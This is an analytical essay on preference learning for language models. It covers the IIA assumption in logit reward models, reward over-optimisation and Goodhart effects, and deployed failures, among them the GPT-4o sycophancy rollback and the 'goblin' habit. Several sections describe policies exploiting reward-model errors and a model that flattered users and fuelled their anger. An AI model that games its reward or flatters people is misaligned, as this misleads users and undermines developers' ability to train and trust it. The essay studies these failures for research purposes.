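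This mistake occurs only under IIA. Suppose that judges could choose from all the messages, with 10 short answers and 100 detailed ones. Each short answer would get 6% of the choices and each detailed one 0.4%, so the odds between them would be 15 to 1. When judges see only one short answer and one detailed one, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Inclusive learning fits the odds from pairs and then generates text as if they also applied to all possible messages. If the judges had chosen from that full set, the same loss would produce the right mix.

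Proposition 6 in the paper by Xu and colleagues covers the case where the number of popular messages stays fixed and the number of less popular ones grows. With a large enough dataset, the policy's total probability for the popular kind then almost certainly goes to zero. This result holds for choice sets of every size from two upwards, so collecting only pairwise comparisons does not prevent it.

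Proposition 7 extends the result to sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which for a pair with winner x and loser y uses the loss

max( 0, ln( π(y)/π(x) ) + δ ),

summed over the recorded choices, plus the same KL penalty. The loss for a pair is zero once the winner is at least exp(δ) times as likely as the loser. The constant δ is a margin that the developer chooses.

With a 60% majority for short answers and a negligible penalty, the SLiC loss is lowest when each short answer is exp(δ) times as likely as each detailed one. A 51% majority would give the same result, because the majority only determines which kind of answer is more likely, while the margin δ determines by how much. With 10 short answers and n detailed ones, the short answers' total share is 10 exp(δ) / (10 exp(δ) + n), which also falls towards zero as n grows.

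| Number of detailed answers | Inclusive learning | SLiC, δ = 1 | Usual RLHF on pairs, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 86% |

The table gives the share of short answers when there are 10 possible short answers. In the last column, the base policy writes short answers 80% of the time, as in the simulation by Xu and colleagues. The number of detailed answers doesn't affect that column, because the usual method multiplies base probabilities, which already divide each kind of answer's total share among its wordings. DPO has the same protection because its score, β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), compares each message's probability with its probability before training.

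The figures for inclusive learning and SLiC assume that the KL penalty is negligible. Both losses sum over the recorded choices, so the penalty becomes negligible with enough data. If a developer averages over the choices instead, the base policy retains more influence. For example, if there are 100 detailed answers and inclusive learning uses pairs sampled from a base policy that writes short answers 80% of the time, the share of short answers falls only to about 70% with β = 1, and to about 22% with β = 0.1.

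Xu and colleagues infer that inclusive learning and SLiC would favour longer messages, because both are biased towards kinds of message with many equivalent versions. They imagine one idea that takes about ten words to express and another that takes about a thousand. If 60% of people prefer the first, a policy should express it more often. But there are far more ways to write the second, so the bias would favour it.

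The paper doesn't test this conjecture experimentally. The formula assumes that probability is spread evenly within each kind, which isn't true of real language models. A policy could match the judges' odds by concentrating the long idea's probability on a few wordings instead of writing the idea more often. Its actual behaviour would depend on how it generalises from the wordings in the dataset to the many that no judge has seen.

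### Matching preferences message by message

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose for preference collapse has a similar weakness. They replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, chosen so that the optimal policy is

π(x) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible message. These are the logit model's choice probabilities for a judge who picks from all messages at once. If the scores come from pairs and there are 10 short answers and n detailed ones, short answers again make up 15/(15 + n) of the output. The base policy's bias is gone, but the number of wordings now determines the result.

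Experiments by Xiao and colleagues show an extreme effect of counting messages in this way. Perplexity, which is higher when a model's choice of each token is less predictable, was about 7 with the usual KL penalty and 2,344 with the new term. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so the number of possible messages is enormous, and most of them are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this number may be the cause, because the reward model still gives each meaningless message a little weight.

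They therefore apply the new term only to messages that the base policy writes with at least a minimum probability. This version produced readable text, and its odds between pairs of answers matched the reward model's more closely than they did with the usual penalty. Their mismatch measure fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But because the measure compares only two answers at a time, it can't show whether a kind of answer has gained a larger total share because it can be worded in more ways.

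Other methods for restoring diversity raise the same issue. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that the optimal policy produces every message above a quality threshold equally often. An idea with a thousand good wordings would then appear a thousand times as often as an idea with one. Sinha and colleagues instead aim to make the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward, where several outputs can count as the same outcome. That works well when the outcome is the final answer to a problem, but for open-ended text, someone has to decide which messages express the same thing.

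### Choosing a set of messages

A developer who wants variety could stop scoring messages separately and score a whole set. One natural measure is how much people value their favourite message in the set. With the logit model's independent Gumbel tastes, the average value of a judge's favourite in the set S is

V(S) = ln Σ exp(r(x)),

plus a constant that is the same for every set and doesn't affect comparisons.

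If two identical messages each score 1.0 and a different message scores 0.8, the logit model gives the identical pair a value of ln(2e), or about 1.69. Replacing one of the identical messages with the different one gives a value of ln(exp(1.0) + exp(0.8)), or about 1.60, so maximising this value selects the identical pair.

| Set | Value under the logit model | Value if the clones share one taste |
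|---|---|---|
| Two clones, 1.0 each | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| One clone at 1.0, a different message at 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The second clone adds nothing for the judge, who values it exactly as much as the first. The logit model still adds 0.69 for it because the model draws a separate taste for each copy.

V(S) increases whenever a message in the set is replaced by one with a higher score, so the best set of a given size always consists of the highest-scoring messages. Separate scoring would select the same set. In the example with short and detailed answers, scores fitted to pairs differ by ln(3/2). If a detailed answer scores 0, two short answers have a value of ln 3, or 1.10, and one of each has a value of ln 2.5, or 0.92. The logit model thus gives a higher value to the pair that satisfies 60% of people than to the pair that satisfies everyone. Some researchers propose scoring whole sets as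 a remedy, but this doesn't help if the value of a set still comes from the logit model.

Dropping the assumption of independent tastes can reverse the choice without changing any message's score. Suppose tastes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and tastes for two near-duplicates have a correlation of ρ. Two near-duplicates that each score 1.0 have a value of about 1 + 0.56√(1 − ρ). One of them plus an unrelated message that scores 0.8 has a value of about 1.47. The near-duplicates have the higher value if tastes for them are independent, but the varied pair does once ρ exceeds about 0.31.

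Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried this kind of selection on a dataset of people's sushi rankings. They fitted a logit model and two probit models, which assume normally distributed tastes and allow them to be correlated. One probit model was fitted to pairs and the other to choices of the best of three. They then used each model to select menus of one, two and three kinds of sushi that maximised the average value of a diner's favourite on the menu.

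For a one-item menu, every model picked toro (fatty tuna). For a two-item menu, the logit model picked toro and maguro, which are both tuna. The probit model fitted to best-of-three choices picked sea urchin and a kind of tuna. (Which kind is unclear, because the paper calls it "maguro" but translates it as fatty tuna.) Sea urchin divides diners, and those who like it tend to care less for tuna, so adding it to the menu serves people whom a second kind of tuna would not.

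With menus of two or three items, more people found their favourite on the menu chosen using the best-of-three probit model than on the one chosen using the logit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues caution that this count doesn't measure how much people value the menu, since someone may like their second choice almost as much as their first.

The probit model fitted to pairwise comparisons chose eel and toro, so it also avoided serving two kinds of tuna. That may be luck, because the same researchers prove that we can't infer correlations between tastes from such comparisons.

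The logit model correctly predicted which of two kinds of sushi a person would prefer 66% of the time, and the best-of-three probit model did so 68% of the time. Despite this small difference, the models chose different menus, so a developer who checks a reward model only on pairs could miss how badly it chooses sets. The experiment used a short menu of familiar foods, whereas a language model would have to learn which of its possible answers appeal to the same people, even though nobody has ranked those answers.

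## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against the scores?

Training a policy for longer or weakening its KL penalty usually raises its average score. At first people like the answers more too, but past some point the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from a vaguer decline, in which too much training makes answers wordy or rigid without measurably exploiting the score.

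IIA is only one reason an answer may score too high. A policy trained hard enough will learn to write such answers whatever the reason, so over-optimisation alone doesn't show that the choice model is wrong.

### Errors that more data removes, and one that it doesn't

In the earlier example, 60% of people want short answers, and judges choose from two short answers and one detailed one. With unlimited data, the logit model scores detailed answers 0.29 higher than short ones, whereas pairwise comparisons would lead to short answers scoring 0.41 higher. The difference between these results, ln 2 or about 0.69, is the error due to IIA. A finite dataset adds a chance error, which shrinks as judges make more choices.

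| Recorded choices | Typical chance error in the gap | Error due to IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.69 |

Under the optimal policy, an error in the gap multiplies the odds between the two kinds of answer by exp(error/β), whether the error is due to chance or to IIA. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a chance error of 0.20 changes the odds by a factor of about 7, and one of 0.02 by a factor of about 1.2. The error due to IIA changes them by a factor of 1,024, however much data the developer collects.

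Restricting the scoring function, as linear reward models do, also causes errors that more data doesn't fix, so such an error need not come from IIA.

### How scores become extreme

If one kind of message wins every comparison, no finite gap in scores fits the data best. The loss for each comparison is ln(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the winner's lead, and it keeps falling as g grows, from 0.0067 at a lead of 5 to 0.000045 at a lead of 10. The propositions of Xu and colleagues include a special clause that sets the scores to zero when the loss has no minimum.

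In practice, the size of the lead depends on when the developer stops training. If the lead grows at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, it increases roughly with the logarithm of training time, so reaching 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. Any choice model that predicts certainty only for an infinite gap has the same problem, so the formula's assumption of independent tastes is not the cause. The problem is more common in small datasets, where a message can win every comparison by chance. For example, a message that people prefer 90% of the time has a 12% chance of winning 20 comparisons out of 20.

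A reward model can also produce extreme scores by extending a pattern beyond its data. Suppose judges compare answers of 100 and 200 words and pick the longer one 73% of the time. A score linear in length then rises by 1 for every 100 words, which puts a 2,000-word answer 18 points above a 200-word one, although no judge has seen an answer that long. If the base policy writes the 2,000-word answer a million times less often than the 200-word one, the optimal policy with β = 1 still writes it 66 times as often.

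The pattern can involve features other than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### A worked example with best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the base policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This selection favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates.

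Suppose quality has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model adds an independent normal error of the same size. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of about 3.5, half of which is quality and half error. With 10,000 answers the score rises to 5.4 and the quality to 2.7, so the score overstates quality by more, but choosing from more answers still improves quality.

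The outcome is different if the reward model overrates some bad answers. Suppose that 79% of answers are ordinary, with quality and score both 0, and 20% are good, with quality and score both 1. The remaining 1% cite an invented source. Their quality is −2, but the reward model scores them 3.

| Answers sampled (n) | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
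| 4 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 1.52 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2.27 | −0.90 |

Small samples usually contain a good answer and no invented source, so selecting the highest-scoring answer helps. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one answer with an invented source, and such an answer always gets the highest score.

An error due to IIA leads to a different curve. For example, a base policy writes short answers 80% of the time, and a reward model fitted to choices from sets of four wrongly scores detailed answers higher. Best-of-n then returns a detailed answer whenever the sample contains one. The share of people who get the kind of answer they want falls from 56% with one answer to 48% with four and 41% with 16, with no initial improvement. The size of the score gap makes no difference because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

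Real answers also differ in quality within each kind. If the reward model measures those differences correctly, selection still finds better answers among the detailed ones, which limits the damage. In a set with *a* answers of the popular kind and *b* of the other, the error due to IIA in the dichotomy model is ln(*a*/*b*). In sets of four this is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, so the chosen answer can be at most 1.1 score points worse than the best answer in the sample.

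In this model, IIA alone can't make quality fall without limit. But it could start such a fall if the reward model attributed the advantage of detailed answers to their length and kept adding points for length beyond the range of its data.

### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with people would require them to judge a great many answers at each stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score.

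The gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers express the amount of optimisation as d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, this needs no measurement, because

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

They fitted the following curves to the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In these curves, the fitted constant α describes how fast optimisation helps at the start, and the fitted constant β describes how fast the benefit disappears. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 150 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d =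 exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the curve to hold there.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000.

Optimising against larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data brought a large improvement, which four passes over the same data did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

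Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

Gao and colleagues relate the curves to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that independent, normally distributed error reduces the gain but can't reverse it, as in the example where half the score was error. They expect the fall came mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which the link between proxy score and gold score weakens.

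The disagreement between judges that makes IIA harmful can't explain the over-optimisation in this experiment, because a single gold score supplied every label. No group of judges split its choices between near-duplicates, and adding copies of other answers couldn't have reversed the order of two answers' average win rates. The experiment can't show what happens when judges disagree, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

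### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

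Under a weak penalty, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. The reinforcement learning curve from the gold model experiment fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well.

The two other methods were IPO and a version of SLiC that compares each probability with the base policy's. All three use DPO's implicit score and differ in how they penalise the gap between winner and loser. When one answer wins every comparison, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the designers of IPO argued that this stops the KL penalty from working. IPO instead uses (g − 1)², which is lowest at a gap of 1. In the experiments, IPO kept policies closer to the base policy and over-optimised less, and the largest model showed little or no decline under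 it. Gaps that grow without limit are thus probably part of the problem, but they can't be all of it, because Rafailov and colleagues observed over-optimisation with all three methods.

The preference data also leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and one judge prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. No judge has seen the third. If the base policy writes all three equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy makes the first two equally likely. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets that condition, and so does one that writes the third 99% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that all three methods can shift probability to outputs absent from the data. The loss contains no information about the third answer,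 so IIA isn't involved.

*RePO* (2025) extends the curve to a method without a base policy by replacing the KL divergence with the average gap between the scores of winning and losing answers.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty discourages outputs that are rare under the reference model, but some score errors are large enough to outweigh it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(tx) P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0.

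With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can raise its average score as far as it likes while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. To see how, suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The base policy then writes an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. A new policy writes such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average score rises by at least about 1, but its KL divergence is only

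0.001 × ln(10⁶) ≈ 0.014.

With a threshold of a million instead of a thousand, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 1 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5. In the heavy-tailed case, the new policy's answers are no better than before, but the reward model wildly overrates a few of them. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

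They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed with no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

To find out which case applies, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates, but found none worth exploiting. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. Neither test covers all possible text, so some extreme errors could remain.

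These results seem to conflict with the gold model experiment, where quality fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors depend on quality. In an example of theirs, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right about answers whose quality is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre ones in between, it makes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Answers scoring above 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, but those scoring above 2 average 0.57 and those scoring above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of the highest scores belong to overrated mediocre answers. (The paper gives the eventual limit as 0. In fact the average turns upwards again and approaches 1, since the best mediocre answers need the least luck.)

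In the dichotomy model, the error due to IIA is bounded, so it can't cause catastrophic Goodhart by itself. But the error depends on quality in a harmful way, because it lowers the scores of the kind of message more people want.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The gold model experiment left open how the benefit of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a simple law. In their theory, the qualities of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p is relevant to any one prompt. The best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above average, and a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The gain is therefore at most

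σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are best. More data also helps only slowly, since doubling the data-limited gain requires raising pM to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. When the labels had no noise, the best gain followed √(ln M) closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.97 and 0.99. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy they can't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M.

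In one version of this experiment, the researchers drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model itself, so IIA held and the proxies' choice formula was exactly right. Limited data still capped the gain, which followed the same kind of curve (R² of about 0.95 to 0.96). So a large part of the shortfall from optimisation would remain even if IIA were true. Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or train a policy, and they name both as future work.

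*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an actual training run on legal questions in which the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers had changed from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

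The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If this is an average per token, as in many training logs, the total for a 400-token answer would be about 3, which is within the range where over-optimisation appeared in other experiments. A small logged figure therefore does not show that a policy has stayed close to its base model.

### Why accuracy on pairs is a poor warning

Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it picks the better of two answers. In the best-of-n example, the reward model with a blind spot correctly ranks 94% of pairs of unequal quality. Yet picking the answer it scores highest out of 100 gives much worse results than picking one at random. This is because the test pairs are mostly typical answers, while optimisation selects the unusual ones with the highest scores.

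Experiments show a similar mismatch. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the accuracy of the implicit scores and the quality of the policy. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reviews other work in which benchmark results failed to track the trained policy's performance, and cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict that performance better than its average does. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from performance after training, and credits the distinction to earlier evaluations. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), says a good benchmark must correlate with the trained policy's performance.

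Averages can hide the same problem during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing mean proxy and gold scores misses differences among the highest-scoring answers, which affect the policy most. The study instead compares the full distributions of the two scores every 300 steps, on 2,000 unseen instructions.

None of these checks will detect an error caused by assuming IIA if the test uses the same kind of choice set as the training data. The logit model can fit such sets perfectly even when its scores rank the responses in the wrong order.

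### How far do the remedies help?

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If three models each independently overrate a random 1% of answers, all three overrate only about one answer in a million, so taking the lowest score removes nearly all of these errors. *PIRA* (2025) describes the robustness of ensembles as partial, and reward models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. The error due to IIA is an extreme case. If every model in the ensemble uses the logit model on the same choice sets, they all have the same 0.69 error, so averaging doesn't reduce it and no disagreement between the models warns the developer.

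Limiting how far the policy moves works for any kind of error, but it also prevents some improvements, as *PIRA* argues. In the gold model experiment, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

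Early stopping requires an independent measure of quality, since the proxy score doesn't show when quality has peaked. It is also useful only if optimisation improves quality at first. In the best-of-n example with the reversed scores, quality falls from the first step, so not optimising at all gives the best result.

Bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because no single answer can have an enormous score. Developers of game-playing systems have long clipped each reward to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bound does harm where extreme outcomes matter. For example, an agent that trades shares would lose its incentive to care about huge gains and losses. A bound also leaves the order of the scores within it unchanged, so it can't correct scores that rank two kinds of answer in the wrong order.

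Retraining the reward model on new choices addresses the policy's drift away from the original data. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, the reinforcement learning curve implies an extra gain of βd ln k, so each added round helps less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports experiments in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, also with diminishing returns.

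Retraining can also undo a reversal due to IIA. With sets of four and a penalty strength of 0.1, the reversed scores reduce short answers from 80% of the policy's output to 17%. If the developer samples new sets from that policy, the support that short answers need to avoid a reversal falls from 66% to about 32%. They have 60% support, so the next reward model scores them higher again. But once short answers dominate the output, the threshold rises and the scores can reverse again. Repeated retraining might therefore make the policy swing back and forth instead of settling on the answers that most people want.

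### Separating the effect of IIA

None of these experiments replaces logit with a choice model that allows for correlated tastes while keeping the data and the amount of optimisation fixed. Rafailov and colleagues compared three losses on the same data, but they used pairwise comparisons, and none of the losses allows for correlated tastes. Xu and colleagues varied the number of answers in each choice set but did not train a policy on text. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the over-optimisation is due to IIA.

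For a direct comparison, researchers would collect choices from sets of three or four answers, including near-duplicates, made by judges who disagree about what they want. They would fit two reward models to these choices, one with the logit formula and one with a formula that allows correlated tastes. Both models would use the same network and score each answer separately. Selecting answers with best-of-n makes the KL divergence easy to match, because the divergence depends only on n as long as no two answers tie. New judges from the same population would then say which of the two selected answers they prefer, or whether each gives them what they want.

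Repeating the comparison with larger and larger datasets would separate the two errors. Any difference between the two reward models that remains with very large datasets would be due to IIA, and the part of each model's shortfall that shrinks as data is added would be due to limited data. A second population, whose choices follow the logit formula with one shared set of scores, would serve as a control. With enough data, the two models should agree on this population, so any lasting difference would have to come from how they were fitted.

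In the dichotomy model, suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and the base policy writes them 80% of the time. With comparison sets of four, choosing the best of 16 answers would satisfy 41% of people under the logit model and 60% under a correct model. About 100 judges per reward model would be enough to detect that difference with 80% power. On a realistic mix of prompts, where near-duplicates sometimes favour the majority and sometimes the minority, the difference would probably be smaller and the study would need many more judges.

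## Do deployed language models show such incentives?

Released language models have flattered their users, picked up odd verbal habits and repeatedly given nearly the same answer. IIA could contribute to each of these behaviours, but so could other flaws in training. An error due to IIA lowers the score of a kind of message that appears in several versions in a choice set, which favours other kinds. The best-documented cases fit this pattern poorly, although developers disclose too little to rule out a contribution from IIA.

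### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

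OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

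Changing the weights on two reward signals is enough to produce such a failure, even if the signals stay the same and the calculation involves no choice formula. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If training uses a weighted average with 30% on user ratings, the candid answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.69. With 40% on user ratings, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72.

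IIA isn't needed to explain the effect of the new signal either. A thumbs-up rates a single message, so IIA has no choice set to apply to unless the developer later turns the ratings into comparisons. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The tests before release are also evidence against IIA as the cause. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version. If IIA had reversed the scores of two kinds of answer, users should have preferred the old version in the side-by-side comparisons. But OpenAI published no separate results for the three measures, so this evidence is weak. Some expert testers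 had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

Users therefore seem to have approved in the moment of responses that weren't good for them over a longer period. More ratings of the same kind would not have fixed this. However, OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and doesn't report training runs with and without the new signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from user ratings. OpenAI also doesn't say how it built the primary signal. IIA could have distorted that signal, but the explanation doesn't require it.

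### The goblin habit

A later case is easier to trace. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the source. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

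The system prompt explained some of this, since it asked for playful language. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but with a weak KL penalty, even a small advantage is enough to shift the model toward them.

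The habit then spread to answers where the reward didn't apply. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Some of those samples come from earlier training runs, so a later model can learn a habit that was rewarded in an earlier one. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

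The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks that the personality's reward encouraged them. The personality produced two thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have removed those even if its reward had no effect. The comparison of scores for the same task and the rise in goblin mentions in answers without the Nerdy prompt are more convincing.

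This was an error in the scores of individual messages. For someone who wants help with code, an answer with a goblin in it and the same answer without one are near-duplicates, so their scores should be almost equal, but the Nerdy reward gave them different scores. The logit model makes a different mistake in the dichotomy model, where it gives near-duplicates the same score but scores them too low relative to messages of another kind.

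### Longer and more heavily formatted answers

Training can also change an answer's length and layout, which is less noticeable than flattery or goblins. In the legal training run described in *Better Call Reward*, answers became longer and gained citations and jargon as their accuracy fell. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared sample answers from successive training stages of two open model families and noticed more formatting, such as bold type, after the last stage. That stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards outputs that pass an automatic correctness check. Because the observation comes from reading examples, we can't tell how large the change was or whether the correctness reward caused it.

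The simplest explanation for such changes is that judges like these features, or that the reward model has learned to associate them with good answers. IIA could also raise the score of long answers, but only with certain choice sets. If 60% of judges prefer short answers, a long answer still scores higher when it competes with three short ones. When one short answer competes with three long ones, the short answer leads by about 1.5, compared with 0.41 in pairwise comparisons.

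The direction of the error depends on which kind of answer is rarer in the choice set. The error would push a model towards longer answers on most prompts only if long answers were consistently in the minority among the candidates. The same applies to formatting and flattery. This could happen early in training, when the base policy seldom writes such answers, but the push should weaken and eventually reverse as they become common and the developer collects new choices. A real preference for length among raters, or a reward model that wrongly scores longer answers as better, can push a model towards length without this imbalance.

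### Sameness within and across models

The largest study of repetitive output is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 language models on 100 of these requests and describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

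The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the sets of 50 answers, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different prompts. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of models. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same sentence.

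Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause. They mention pretraining data, preference training, memorisation and contamination as possibilities, and suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from one another's models. The similarity across developers is some evidence against IIA as the main cause. IIA would push different companies' models towards the same answers only if the companies had collected choice sets with the same imbalance, whereas shared text would do so directly.

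The study also tested whether models' scores match human opinion. For 50 of the prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers compared these judgments with scores from six leading reward models, 56 language models and four AI judges. The scores tracked average human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed.

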